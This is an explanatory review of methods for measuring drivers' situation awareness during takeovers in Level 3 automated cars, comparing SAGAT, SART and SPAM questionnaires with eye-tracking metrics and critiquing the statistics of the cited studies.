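# Measuring drivers' situation awareness during takeover: questionnaires compared with eye-movement metrics

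## What is situation awareness during a takeover, and what would it take to measure it?

Situation awareness (SA) is a person's running knowledge of what is around them, what it means and what is about to happen. In research on automated cars, it matters most when the car hands control back to a driver who has been doing something else. For example, a driver might be reading on a phone on a motorway while the car steers and brakes for itself at 100 km/h. An alarm sounds and a message appears on the dashboard because roadworks have closed the lane ahead. The first cones are seven seconds, or about 195 metres, away. In the next lane, a van 40 metres behind is approaching at 120 km/h.

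The car in this example has conditional automation, which is Level 3 on SAE International's scale. It drives itself and the driver may do other things, but the driver must take over when the car issues a signal called a takeover request. The driver must be in control within seven seconds of the request, a period called the time budget.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which governs automated lane keeping on motorway-type roads, already covers parts of this scene. It lists road construction as an example of an unplanned event, for which the car must issue a takeover request as soon as it detects the problem. The car keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver does not respond, the car must bring itself to a stop, but it must wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins, unless there is a severe failure. Whatever the driver was watching on the car's own screens must switch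 off as soon as the request is issued, but the driver's phone stays on.

Experiments often allow less time than that. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, put the typical range in simulator research at 2 to 12 seconds. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, gave drivers seven seconds to avoid running into a crash ahead. Avetisyan, Yang and Zhou (2024), in *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving*, also allowed seven seconds. Their simulated car met a construction zone and other hazards, and made an emergency stop if the driver was too slow.

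Carmakers are preparing to put more drivers in this position. Volkswagen has begun testing Level 3 cars in Hefei, China, and aims to deliver them in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). General Motors plans to introduce its eyes-off system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*).

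### Three levels, and a dispute about them

The most influential definition of SA, by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, divides it into three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the surroundings. The driver with the phone reaches this level on seeing the cones ahead and the van in the mirror. Level 2 is understanding what they mean. The driver now recognises that the cones close this lane but leave the next one open, and that the van is gaining. Level 3 is anticipating what will happen next. A van travelling 20 km/h faster than the car closes a 40-metre gap in about seven seconds, so it will draw level just as the lane runs out. A driver who anticipates this eases off and merges behind the van, while one who has only reached level 1 may steer into it despite having seen it.

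Drivers build up the parts of this picture at different rates. Lu and his co-authors showed 34 people animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of a three-lane road. After each clip, the participants recreated its last moment by placing cars on a plan of the road and marking whether each was slower than their own car, faster or the same speed. Their counts of the cars stopped improving once clips reached about 7 seconds, and their placement of the cars at about 12, but their judgement of relative speed was still improving at 20. By those figures, the driver in the example could reach the cones knowing that there was a van and roughly where it was, but not how fast it was closing. The participants watched a screen and did not steer, so the exact times may differ in a real car, but the order is probably the same, because a driver has to find a car before judging its speed.

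Some researchers doubt that the three levels describe a single thing. Nadine Sarter and David Woods wrote in 1995 that SA is "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities". Other critics object that perceiving, understanding and anticipating are too intertwined to separate into levels, because drivers' expectations determine where they look, and what they find changes their expectations. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier systematic reviews, similarly concludes that the meaning of SA depends on the setting and on whether researchers are studying a person, a team or a whole system.

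The dispute affects how to interpret a disagreement between a questionnaire and an eye tracker. If SA is one quantity, the two should agree about the same driver, and if they differ, at least one is faulty. If SA is a label for several processes, both may be working properly and still give different results, since a driver can look straight at the van and misjudge its speed.

### Why a takeover is a hard case

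A pilot or an air traffic controller usually follows the traffic continuously, and a researcher can sample their situation awareness at many points in a long session. A driver who has been using a phone starts a takeover with almost no situation awareness. According to Louw and colleagues, drivers' attention drifts from the traffic and the state of the automation to other activities during automated driving, and their ability to perceive, comprehend and predict events on the road may suffer.

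Drivers have to regain awareness from that low point within seconds, and they are physically ready to drive before they understand the scene. In one simulator experiment that Lu and his co-authors cite, drivers on average looked up from their task half a second after the request, had their hands on the wheel after a second and a half, and checked a mirror after about three seconds. In *Take over!*, Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) cite studies of urgent takeovers in which drivers grabbed the wheel or braked after about one second, and doubt that this is enough time to understand the scene. Hands on the wheel are therefore poor evidence of awareness. An awareness score also means little unless we know which moment it refers to. In *Modelling the Dynamics of Driver Situation Awareness in Automated Driving*, the same three researchers treat SA as a level that depends on the time since the transition,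 whereas a questionnaire at the end of the drive gives one score for the whole recovery period.

Drivers also regain awareness at different rates. In work by Eriksson and Stanton, described by EE World Online, drivers took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent. The hazard itself can also interfere with awareness. In *Take over!*, 32 people rebuilt traffic scenes from clips with and without a stationary car in their lane. The car made no major difference to their accuracy except in the shortest clips, which lasted one second, where people did worse when it was there. The researchers attribute this to the threat keeping people's eyes off the rear-view mirror. Cones ahead could likewise keep a driver from checking the mirror and seeing a van.

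Measuring situation awareness can also interfere with the takeover. The most direct check on what a driver knows is a freeze probe, in which the researcher stops the simulation, blanks the screens and asks about the scene. In the middle of a seven-second takeover, this interrupts the manoeuvre under study and gives the driver time to think that they would not have on a real road. The questions can also act as cues, an objection that Sarter and Woods raised against the method. For example, a driver who is asked whether there was a vehicle in the next lane learns that the next lane matters.

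Questioning drivers after the takeover avoids interrupting it, but by then they know how it turned out. As a compromise, Avetisyan et al. had drivers rate their own awareness from 0 to 3 every 30 seconds during the drive. However, a takeover with a seven-second limit can begin and end between two ratings.

### Asking the driver and watching the eyes

Researchers have two main ways around these difficulties. They can ask drivers questions, or they can record where drivers look and compute numbers from the recording. Some questions have right answers, as in the standard freeze-probe method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Others ask for the driver's own judgement, as in the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), a self-rating that drivers complete after the event. Liang and colleagues used both approaches. Their drivers answered questions based on SART after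 each of nine takeovers and wore eye-tracking glasses, which supplied 13 further indicators of SA.

When people look over a scene, their eyes mostly move in quick jumps, called saccades, with brief rests between them, called fixations. To relate these movements to the road, researchers divide the view into areas of interest, such as a mirror or the road ahead, and assign each stretch of gaze to one of them. Lu and his co-authors used four areas, the centre of the road and three mirrors, and counted a glance at a mirror only if the gaze stayed there for at least 200 milliseconds. Researchers can use such data to calculate how long a driver looked at the mirrors, or how evenly the gaze was spread over the whole view.

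These units depend on rules that the researcher chooses, so eye-tracking data involve some judgement even before anyone interprets them. Liang and colleagues counted gaze as a fixation when it moved more slowly than 900 pixels per second, whereas Avetisyan and colleagues did so when the gaze points clustered within one degree. The same recording could give different numbers of fixations under the two rules.

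Rules for approving cars already use gaze to judge whether a driver is attentive. Under UN Regulation No. 157, a driver counts as attentive when looking mainly at the road ahead or at the rear-view mirrors, or when the head is turned mainly towards the driving task. The driver in the example would meet this standard by looking up and staring at the cones, even without knowing there was a van.

### The tests a measure must pass

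A reliable method gives similar scores when a driver goes through two equivalent takeovers and understands them equally well. If it gives 80 the first time and 30 the second, it is mostly recording noise. A sensitive method detects real differences in understanding. For example, people who have had twelve seconds to study a road should, as a group, score higher than people who have had three.

A consistent and sensitive method can still measure the wrong thing, so its validity also needs to be checked. Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same thing. For example, drivers who answer most questions about the scene correctly should also have gaze patterns that indicate high awareness. Discriminant validity is independence from things other than situation awareness, so a nervous driver who knows exactly where the other vehicles are should not get a low score for being nervous.

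A measure of SA has predictive validity if its scores predict an outcome that should depend on awareness, such as how safely drivers merge. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies across many kinds of work, found a moderate positive association between SA and performance. For takeovers, predictive validity also depends on which outcome is chosen, because a measure might predict response speed well but safety poorly. Liang and colleagues point out that a driver can take over quickly by braking hard, which is uncomfortable and puts pressure on the vehicles behind.

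### How to read a correlation

Much of the evidence on these tests is reported as a correlation coefficient, r, which ranges from −1 to 1. At 1, two measures rise and fall together perfectly. At −1, one falls exactly as the other rises, and at 0 they show no consistent tendency either way.

The 2017 clip experiment provides examples of correlations of different sizes, all calculated from the participants' rank order. How often people glanced at the mirrors correlated at −0.79 with the share of their gaze on the centre of the road, which is almost inevitable because people cannot look at both at once. Errors in the number of cars correlated at 0.57 with errors in their positions, so people who miscounted cars also tended to misplace them, though with many exceptions. People's ratings of the task's difficulty correlated at only 0.21 with their position errors. Squaring r gives a rough idea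 of how much of the variation two measures share, here about 62, 32 and 4 per cent.

The correlation of 0.21 comes from about 30 people, so the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.5. A statistically nonsignificant result in a study this small is weak evidence that two measures are unrelated.

The usefulness of a self-rating also depends on whether the researcher is comparing scenes or people. Across the 24 traffic scenes, the average rating of whether people had had enough time correlated with clip length at above 0.9. Across individuals, the same rating correlated with position errors at only −0.14. The rating was sensitive to viewing time, but people who felt they had had enough time were not reliably the ones who knew where the cars were, so it had little convergent validity as a measure of differences in awareness between people.

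### No agreed yardstick

SA has no universally accepted reference against which to check a new measure. *Measuring Situation Awareness* comes closest to naming one. It recommends SAGAT as the current gold standard because SAGAT has more evidence of validity than any rival. But that evidence comes largely from reviews by Endsley, whose three-level model SAGAT follows, and researchers often validate other tools against SAGAT or the same model. Someone who rejects the model therefore has little reason to accept SAGAT as the reference. In practice, each research group picks its own reference. Lu and his co-authors compared people's answers with the true positions of the cars, while Avetisyan and her co-authors took the drivers' own ratings as the truth and trained a model to reproduce them.

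Comparing a questionnaire with an eye metric cannot show whether either one measures situation awareness correctly. If they disagree, either could be wrong, or each could be accurate about a different part of awareness. Even when they agree, they may share an error. For example, stress could lower drivers' ratings of themselves and narrow their gaze, so the two scores would correlate even if neither reflected what the drivers knew. Better evidence would come from testing whether each score rises when drivers have longer to look, and whether drivers with high scores respond better to traffic, for example by letting a van go by.

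## How are awareness questionnaires adapted to a takeover?

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) became known through its use in fighter cockpit simulators, where a researcher could stop a mission several times and ask the pilot where the other aircraft were. A takeover lasts seconds and may happen only once in a drive, so researchers who use SAGAT to study automated cars have to reconsider what to ask, when to stop the simulation and how to score the answers. Some prefer not to stop the simulation, and either question drivers while the car is moving or have them rate their own awareness afterwards.

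### SAGAT from start to finish

Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995), a volume of conference papers, includes Mica Endsley's instructions for the technique. Before anyone drives, the researcher works out what a person needs to know to do the task well and turns this into questions, or queries, at all three levels of SA. For the driver approaching the roadworks, a level 1 query might be whether there was a vehicle in the next lane, a level 2 query whether the driver needed to change lanes, and a level 3 query whether the van would have drawn level before the cones.

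Every query needs a correct answer. For level 1 queries, the simulator can supply the answer because it can log every vehicle's position and speed at the moment of the freeze. It may have no answer to questions about what the scene meant or what would have happened next, so Endsley suggests that an experienced observer with access to all the information should judge those. At the higher levels, the "true state of the scene" is therefore partly an expert's opinion.

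Participants then practise until they are comfortable with the questions, which usually takes three to five trial stops. The researcher tells them to attend to their task as they normally would and to treat the questions as secondary.

Of the original rules, those for timing the freeze suit takeovers least. Endsley recommends stopping at random moments, at least three to five minutes into a run, because people who can predict a stop will prepare for it. But a researcher studying takeovers wants to know what drivers have grasped at a particular moment, say five seconds after the request, and a random stop will almost always miss it. Freezing at the same point in every takeover solves this problem, but drivers may soon learn to expect a memory test after each request and start memorising cars.

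During the freeze, the researcher hides every display and the driver answers from memory. Endsley prefers to draw the questions at random from the full list each time, because people shift their attention towards whatever they expect to be asked. If drivers know the questions will be about mirrors, they may score higher on mirrors but know less about the road ahead. Drivers who are unsure should guess, with no penalty for a wrong answer.

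The researcher compares each answer with the true value and counts it as correct if it falls within a tolerance band. Endsley gives the example of accepting a speed within 10 mph (16 km/h) of the real one. If the van was doing 120 km/h, an answer of 108 km/h would be correct under that rule but wrong under a band of 10 km/h. Blank answers count as wrong, and the score leaves out queries that the researcher did not ask. The usual score is the percentage correct.

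Finally, the simulation resumes where it stopped. To test whether the interruption changes what people do next, Endsley had six former fighter pilots fly 90 simulated missions. In a third of them the pilots knew there would be no stop, in a third they expected a stop that never came, and in a third they had a two-minute stop. The numbers of aircraft they shot down and lost did not differ significantly between the three conditions. This is some evidence that stops don't affect performance in air combat, though six pilots is a small sample. The evidence is weaker for takeovers, because a two-minute pause would be about 17 times as long as the manoeuvre it interrupts.

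Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) avoided some of these difficulties in *Effects of Augmented-Reality-Based Assisting Interfaces on Drivers' Object-wise Situational Awareness*. Their 20 drivers supervised a Level 2 car, which requires the driver to watch the road throughout, and the researchers froze the simulation while the car waited at junctions. They removed the pedestrians, vehicles and traffic lights but left the empty road in view, with several regions marked on it, rather than blanking the screens. Drivers named the regions where they believed someone had been and rated their confidence in each from 0 to 100. The researchers also stopped the car at other junctions and asked dummy questions, such as what colour the traffic light was, to make the test harder to prepare for.

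They also built pairs of junctions with identical events and froze one of each pair a second later than the other, to see what drivers learned in that second. A researcher could likewise freeze equivalent takeovers at different moments to trace how awareness builds up. However, Gao and colleagues analysed answers only for regions that contained the road users of interest, so a driver who confidently named every region would have scored perfectly. Stephen Collier and Knut Follesø dealt with this problem by counting false alarms as well as correct detections in a version of SAGAT for nuclear control rooms, which they describe in the volume edited by Garland and Endsley.

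### Which questions matter?

Scoring SAGAT as a plain percentage of correct answers gives every query equal weight. In *Situational Awareness in the Context of Automated Driving*, Schwindt, von Graevenitz and Abendroth (2023) object that a driver can earn as much credit for knowing the colour of a roadside billboard as for noticing what the vehicle in front is doing. They set out to choose queries specifically for takeovers and weight them by relevance.

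The researchers first collected all the information that seven earlier driving studies had asked about. They sorted it by scenario, which gave 56 candidate items for a takeover caused by roadworks and 62 for one caused by an accident. The items covered the driver's own car and what it needed to do, the surrounding vehicles, traffic rules and signs, navigation, and the cause of the takeover request. In an online survey, 78 people read a description of each scenario and rated how important each item was for taking over safely, on a six-point scale with no neutral midpoint. The researchers removed outlying ratings, then normalised each item's average and squared it to get the item's weight.

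Because relevance is squared, an item half as relevant as another counts only a quarter as much. The invented example below shows the effect on two drivers who each answer two of four questions correctly.

| Question | Relevance, from 0 to 1 | Weight | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a van in the next lane? | 0.9 | 0.81 | right | wrong |
| Which lane was closed? | 0.8 | 0.64 | right | wrong |
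| What was the speed limit? | 0.5 | 0.25 | wrong | right |
| How many workers were there? | 0.2 | 0.04 | wrong | right |

Both drivers score 50 per cent without weights. Weighting raises the score of driver A, who is better prepared to merge, to 83 per cent (1.45 of the 1.74 available) and lowers driver B's to 17 per cent (0.29).

The idea has a precedent in air traffic control. *The Development of Situation Awareness Measures in ATM Systems*, a methods review, describes SALSA, a variant of SAGAT from the Technical University of Berlin. Experts watched a replay of each session and judged which items had been relevant at the time, and only correct answers to relevant items counted. Relevance could therefore change from minute to minute, whereas the weights from the online survey are fixed for a whole scenario and come from people who had only read about it.

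Schwindt and colleagues then tested their weights in a driving simulator with 32 people, 25 of them men. Each person went through both scenarios, reading on a phone or tablet for about ten minutes while the car drove itself. A takeover request came with a sound, a visual message and a countdown on the head-up display. Shortly before the countdown ran out, the simulation froze without warning and the driver answered 21 questions of high, medium and low relevance, covering all three levels of SA. The drive then resumed, and the driver had to steer through the roadworks or past the accident.

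In the roadworks scenario, the average score was 45.8 per cent unweighted and 55.8 per cent weighted, a statistically significant difference. The difference was not significant in the accident scenario. Neither score correlated with any measure of how well people took over in either scenario. The researchers had planned to prefer whichever score correlated more strongly with performance, so they could not say which was better.

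In the roadworks scenario, the weighted score was ten points higher than the unweighted score, which was calculated from the same answers, because drivers did better on the questions that carried more weight. They got about 71 per cent of the high-relevance and medium-relevance questions right, but only 14 per cent of the low-relevance ones. The researchers infer that drivers look first at what matters most. This is plausible, but some of the less relevant items may also have been harder to know. In both scenarios the typical driver got none of the navigation questions right, and a person who has been reading for ten minutes has little reason to know the distance to the next exit.

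The significance test is also flawed. The paper reports t(62), which implies a comparison between two separate groups of 32 people. Both scores came from the same 32 people, so the test should have been paired, with 31 degrees of freedom. A paired test would probably have made the difference look more certain, because the two scores must rise and fall together, and it might have changed the result for the accident scenario. Even a paired test could not have shown that weighting makes the score more accurate.

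The lack of a correlation with performance matters more, but the sample may have been too small to detect one. With 32 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be significant, so if the true value were 0.3, a study of this size would find no significant correlation about six times in ten. The researchers also suggest that the scenarios may have been too easy and the performance measures too crude. For example, drivers who intervened sooner also braked harder, so a fast takeover was not necessarily a good one.

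The procedure may also have hidden a link between awareness and driving. The researchers measured awareness before driving, with a freeze of up to six minutes in between. During the freeze, a driver who had missed a vehicle in the next lane had time to think, and the 21 questions hinted at what was important. The researchers cite later work by Endsley to argue that a pause of under six minutes should not affect performance. In her 1995 chapter, however, the limit of five or six minutes is how long people can still remember the scene. The stops she tested for effects on performance lasted two minutes.

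Schwindt and colleagues also checked each question separately and found some correlations. In the accident scenario, people who knew about a vehicle beside them took over earlier, while those who knew the speed limit took over later. In the roadworks scenario, people who knew about a vehicle behind them took over earlier, while those who knew which lanes were affected took over later. These results deserve little weight, because 21 questions, eight performance measures and two scenarios make 336 possible correlations. About 17 of those would be significant by chance alone, and the researchers report seven. Even if the links are real, it is unclear which causes which. The researchers point out that people who took over late may have known more because they had spent longer looking.

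### Rebuilding the scene

A question such as "was there a vehicle in the next lane?" can only be answered right or wrong. The 2017 clip experiment by Lu and colleagues used a finer scale, with participants rebuilding the traffic on a plan of the road. Each clip showed four or six cars around the participant's own, which was in the middle lane, and participants could place between one and eight cars.

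To score a reconstruction, a computer matches the cars the driver placed to the real ones. It tries every possible pairing and keeps the one with the smallest total distance, which is the position error. Suppose a driver remembers one car 30 metres ahead on the left and another 20 metres behind on the right, when the cars were really 40 metres ahead and 25 metres behind. The position error is 10 plus 5, or 15 metres. For speed, each car adds 0 to the error if the driver is right, 1 if the driver confuses "same" with "faster" or "slower", and 2 if the driver confuses "faster" with "slower".

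This method captures degrees of knowledge that a right-or-wrong query misses, but its scores don't reflect how dangerous each mistake is. Lanes in the clips were 3.5 metres wide, so putting a car in the wrong lane adds only 3.5 metres to the error, while misjudging its distance along the road by 10 metres adds 10, although the first mistake is far more likely to cause a collision when merging. The researchers acknowledge this weakness. When they looked at sideways errors alone, these stopped decreasing after three seconds of viewing, which suggests that people quickly learn which lane a car is in.

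The design also separates the effect of viewing time from the difficulty of particular scenes. Each of the 24 final scenes had a shorter and a longer version, which started at different moments but ended identically, and half of the participants saw each version. More viewing time helped in most scenes. The longer version produced smaller errors in the number of cars for 21 scenes, in their positions for 20 and in their speeds for 23.

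How much time people need may depend on the traffic researchers choose to show. In the 2017 clips, the other cars drove at most 9 km/h faster or slower than the participant's, and judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. In the follow-up by Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020), *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making*, the difference was 20 km/h, and in clips without a hazard, speed errors fell between one and three seconds and then hardly changed up to nine. This is probably partly because a large difference in speed is easier to see.

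The 2020 experiment also gave participants a reason to pay attention to the traffic. In 16 of the 28 clips, a car ahead braked to a standstill about 20 metres away, too close for the participant's car to avoid it by braking. After each clip, the 32 participants had five seconds to choose between steering left, steering right, braking and doing nothing. They then rated the danger before rebuilding the scene.

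Participants found the clips with a hazard much more dangerous than those without, but the hazard made them worse at rebuilding the scene only in the one-second clips. The hazard may have kept them from looking at the rear-view mirror, and the eye-tracking data support this explanation. At the end of the one-second clips, 10 per cent of participants were looking at the mirror when there was a hazard, compared with 48 per cent when there was not.

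How accurately participants rebuilt the scene was only loosely related to whether they chose the right action. Those who made smaller speed errors made better decisions (a correlation of −0.43 between errors and correct decisions), but errors in the number and positions of cars were almost unrelated to decisions. In some hazard clips, steering right was the only way out because there was a car on the left. Of the participants who correctly chose right, 31 per cent then placed no car close by on the left.

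Lu and colleagues suggest that these people may have acted on instinct or habit, or may have noticed the car without being sure where to place it on a plan. They may also have forgotten it, since up to 15 seconds could pass between the end of the clip and the start of the reconstruction. A poor reconstruction therefore does not prove that the driver failed to see something.

Watching clips also differs from taking over. The participants knew that a memory task was coming, had nothing else to do and never steered. Most were young engineering students, who tend to have good spatial skills. The researchers accepted some of this artificiality on purpose, because people who can steer and brake each create a different traffic scene, which makes it hard to compare what they know.

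### Asking without stopping the car

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) avoids both the freeze and the reliance on memory. Francis Durso and his colleagues based it on the idea that a person with good SA doesn't have to remember every detail but knows where to find it. *The Development of Situation Awareness Measures in ATM Systems* describes how it works with air traffic controllers. The researcher calls the controller on the workstation telephone while the simulation continues and all the displays stay on. When the controller picks up, the researcher asks a question, such as which of two aircraft is lower, and times the reply. The delay before the controller picks up serves as a measure of workload, and the delay before a correct answer serves as a measure of SA.

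In a car, a recorded voice could ask whether the vehicle in the next lane is faster or slower. A driver who already knows will answer sooner than one who has to check the mirror. But the question and answer could easily take three or four of the seven seconds available. Response time would also depend on how busy the driver was, so a driver who sensibly steered before answering would appear less aware. The question itself may also cause the glance at the mirror, which is a problem for a study that also records eye movements.

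Shorter questions reduce the interruption. The same review describes a method in which helicopter pilots rehearsed one- or two-word questions before the flight, then answered each with a simple reply and said how confident they were in it. But the reviewers saw a risk that answering would become the pilots' main task.

Daze applies the idea to automated cars. *Toward Measurement of Situation Awareness in Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) describes how it measures SA during the drive through alerts about events on the road, in a format like that of the apps people already use when driving. Its developers tried it in a simulator and on real roads, where traffic can't be frozen. It suits long stretches of automated driving better than the takeover itself, because an alert in those few seconds would compete with the manoeuvre for the driver's attention, as a spoken question does.

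### SART and what its total hides

In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), drivers rate ten aspects of their experience after the event, from 1 (low) to 7 (high), rather than being tested on what they know. Three items concern the demands of the situation (how unstable, complex and variable it was). On the Inclusive Interaction Lab's form, the first of these begins "How changeable is the situation?" Four items concern the supply of attention (how alert the driver was, how much they concentrated, how they divided their attention and how much mental capacity they had to spare). The remaining three concern understanding (the quantity and quality of the information the driver took in, and how familiar the situation was).

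The researcher adds up the ratings in each group and combines them:

SA = understanding − (demand − supply)

Demand and understanding have three items each and supply has four, so the total can range from −14 to 46. A driver who answers 4 to every item scores 16.

Two drivers can get the same score from very different ratings. Suppose that, after the takeover at the roadworks, one driver's ratings add up to 15 for understanding, 12 for demand and 18 for supply. The score is 15 − (12 − 18), or 21. A second driver's ratings add up to only 9 for understanding, 6 for demand and 18 for supply, which gives 9 − (6 − 18), also 21. The second driver's lower demand offsets the lower understanding. Missing a hazard can therefore raise the score, because a driver who doesn't notice the van and sees an empty road has little reason to rate the situation as complex.

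SART totals are also hard to compare between studies because researchers use different versions. A short form has one rating for each of the three dimensions, so its total runs from −5 to 13. The guide *Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART)* describes a version for pilots with 14 ratings, including one for how good their awareness is.

Studies can also differ in how they calculate scores. Petersen, Robert and colleagues (2019), in *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance*, had 30 people complete SART after each of three simulated drives. On every drive, they had to take control to get around stopped cars while working on a touchscreen task. The car gave no warning in one drive, announced a stopped vehicle in another, and in the third also told drivers whether to act. The published SA scores were 7.9, 8.2 and 8.9, respectively.

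Petersen and colleagues state the usual formula, using the average rating for each dimension. In the drive without warnings, the averages were 4.3 for understanding, 3.6 for supply and 2.8 for demand, which should give 5.1 (4.3 + 3.6 − 2.8). The published total of 7.9 is understanding plus supply, without demand subtracted, and the 8.2 has the same problem. Correcting the totals would probably not change the order of the three drives, because demand was highest in the drive without warnings. But the published totals aren't comparable with those from studies that subtract demand.

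### Why scores from different studies do not line up

Scores are coarser when there are fewer questions. With the 21 questions that Schwindt and colleagues asked, one lucky guess raises a score by about five percentage points, whereas with four questions it raises it by 25. The chance of a lucky guess also depends on the question. A driver who guesses whether a car was slower, faster or the same speed will be right a third of the time, but has little chance of guessing the position of six cars. Endsley reports that 30 to 60 answers to each query for each design tested were adequate in earlier studies. A takeover study can reach that number by pooling answers across drivers, which is enough to compare two warning systems. The pooled answers are much less informative about any one driver, who may have answered each question only once.

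Scores also depend on when the researcher asks. Schwindt and colleagues froze the scene near the end of the countdown, when drivers had had most of their time to look around, whereas some clips in the Delft experiments lasted only a second. A low score may therefore be due to early testing. A SART rating isn't tied to a single moment, and in Petersen and colleagues' study it covered ten minutes and at least two takeovers.

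A single total score also hides differences between drivers. In a questionnaire with nine queries at level 1 and six each at levels 2 and 3, one driver might answer all nine level 1 queries correctly, four at level 2 and none at level 3. Another might get five, four and four. Both score 13 out of 21, or 62 per cent, but the first has seen every vehicle without anticipating what any of them will do. The first driver might well score higher on eye-movement metrics, and a researcher who had only the totals would conclude that the two methods disagreed.

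## What do questionnaire scores capture, and how valid are they?

SAGAT and SART can give opposite results for the same driver even when the researcher uses both correctly. For example, suppose the simulation freezes five seconds after the takeover request, and the driver at the roadworks cannot say whether there is a van in the next lane. When the drive resumes, the van happens to brake and the merge goes smoothly. On SART, the driver then gives high ratings for alertness and for the amount of information taken in. The SAGAT score is low because it reflects what the driver could recall about the scene at one instant, while the SART score is high because it reflects the driver's impression of the whole episode, including how demanding it felt and how well it ended.

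### What self-ratings pick up

The two scores would still tend to agree if people were good judges of their own awareness. Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis, *The Divergence of Objective and Subjective Situation Awareness*, compared self-ratings with probes, which are questions with right answers. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, by Laura Moens and colleagues, summarises the results. Some studies found moderate correlations between SART and SAGAT or SPAM, but most found no significant correlation. Results for two other rating scales were just as mixed. Small samples may explain some of the non-significant results, but probably not most of them. In a study of 24 people, a true correlation of 0.7 would be significant more than nine times in ten, so researchers would rarely have missed a strong link between self-ratings and knowledge.

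Endsley's explanation is that self-ratings reflect confidence and workload more than awareness. Moens and colleagues describe a study that measured confidence and knowledge separately, using a method called QUASA, in which people answer questions about the situation and state how sure they are of each answer. SART scores in that study correlated positively with confidence and negatively with accuracy.

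A higher workload can lower a SART score even when understanding changes little. In *The effects of a dual task on gaze behavior*, pilots with few flying hours flew a simulator with and without a second task. The second task lowered their average SART score from 21.5 to 18.0. Ratings of demand rose from 6.3 to 10.7 and ratings of attention supplied rose from 17.7 to 19.3, while understanding did not change significantly. The drop in understanding, calculated from the SART formula, was only about 0.7 points, a fifth of the total drop of 3.5. A researcher who had only the total scores might conclude that the pilots understood the situation much less well, when most of the drop came from the higher workload.

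Workload and situation awareness are related, so a measure of awareness should not be completely independent of workload. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, found that awareness fell by about 20 per cent as workload increased among people using unmanned vehicles for inspections. SART is flawed because it subtracts demand even from the scores of people who cope well with it.

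Hindsight can also distort self-ratings. Moens and colleagues warn that people who have performed well may overrate their awareness, while those who have performed badly may underrate it. Any correlation between SART scores and takeover quality may therefore arise partly because drivers judge their awareness by the outcome. Having drivers rate themselves during a freeze, before they know the outcome, would remove this bias but interrupt the task.

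Drivers' impressions of their own awareness are still worth measuring, because confidence affects what people do next. A driver who feels sure that the next lane is empty has no reason to check the mirror again. *Skilled and unaware* (2017), a study of teams, concluded that actual knowledge of the situation is always important, but that a low opinion of one's own awareness can sometimes help because it motivates people to regulate their behaviour. In a takeover, self-ratings may be most informative when compared with a test of knowledge, because drivers who rate themselves highly but answer badly are the most likely to merge without looking.

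### How often SAGAT finds an expected difference

The main evidence for SAGAT comes from *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021), which covers 243 studies of SAGAT, SPAM and their variants. To assess sensitivity, Endsley took studies where researchers had reason to expect a difference in SA, such as between experts and novices or between two displays, and counted how often the measure detected one.

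SAGAT did so in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies. The rate was 94 per cent in the 64 studies that used it as intended, with freezes during the scenario, separate analysis of each level or query, and enough participants, so it was about 79 per cent in the other 88. The rate was 64 per cent for SPAM and 73 per cent for other questions asked while the task continued.

Endsley devised SAGAT, so she was assessing her own method. Her count also assumes that the expected differences were real. If a new display did not improve awareness and SAGAT showed no improvement, she counted the study against SAGAT, even though that result was correct. She also counted differences that arose by chance in SAGAT's favour. The comparison with SPAM has a similar weakness, because researchers who chose SPAM may have been looking for subtler effects. Unless the SPAM studies went through the same selection, it is fairer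 to compare SPAM's 64 per cent with 85.5 per cent than with 94.

In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) identified a deeper problem with the counting, which gave a paper full marks for a single significant result in the expected direction, no matter how many of its other results were not significant. They showed this in detail for the link between SA and performance, and pointed out that the sensitivity count used the same rule.

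The rule favours studies that run many tests. If two groups of drivers are equally aware, comparing them on a single query has a 5 per cent chance of producing a false positive. With ten independent queries, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. With 21, the number that Schwindt and colleagues asked, it is about 66 per cent. Real queries overlap, so the true figures would be lower. Endsley's criteria for using SAGAT properly included analysing the answers by level or query, so some of the rise from 79 to 94 per cent may be due to extra tests rather than better measurement.

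Endsley averaged only the correlations with performance that were significant or nearly so, which gave 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM. When Bakdash and colleagues included all 241 correlations reported in 38 of the same papers, the average across all measures fell from 0.46 to 0.29, and 92 per cent of the individual correlations were below the original average.

A typical paper in this group had 24 participants and three correlations for each measure. If the true correlation is 0.29, one test on 24 people has a 41 per cent chance of being significant. The chance that at least one of three is significant is 1 − 0.59³, or 79 per cent, so most such papers would count as successes even though most individual tests would not be significant. The corrected average may still be too high, because 14 of the papers mentioned a total of 139 further tests without giving usable figures.

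Endsley's reason for the selection was that not all awareness is relevant to every kind of performance. In a takeover, for example, knowing the speed limit may do little to help a driver avoid the cones. But researchers need to decide which knowledge is relevant before they see the results, as Schwindt and colleagues did with their survey. Otherwise, they can dismiss a failed prediction as irrelevant and leave it out of the average.

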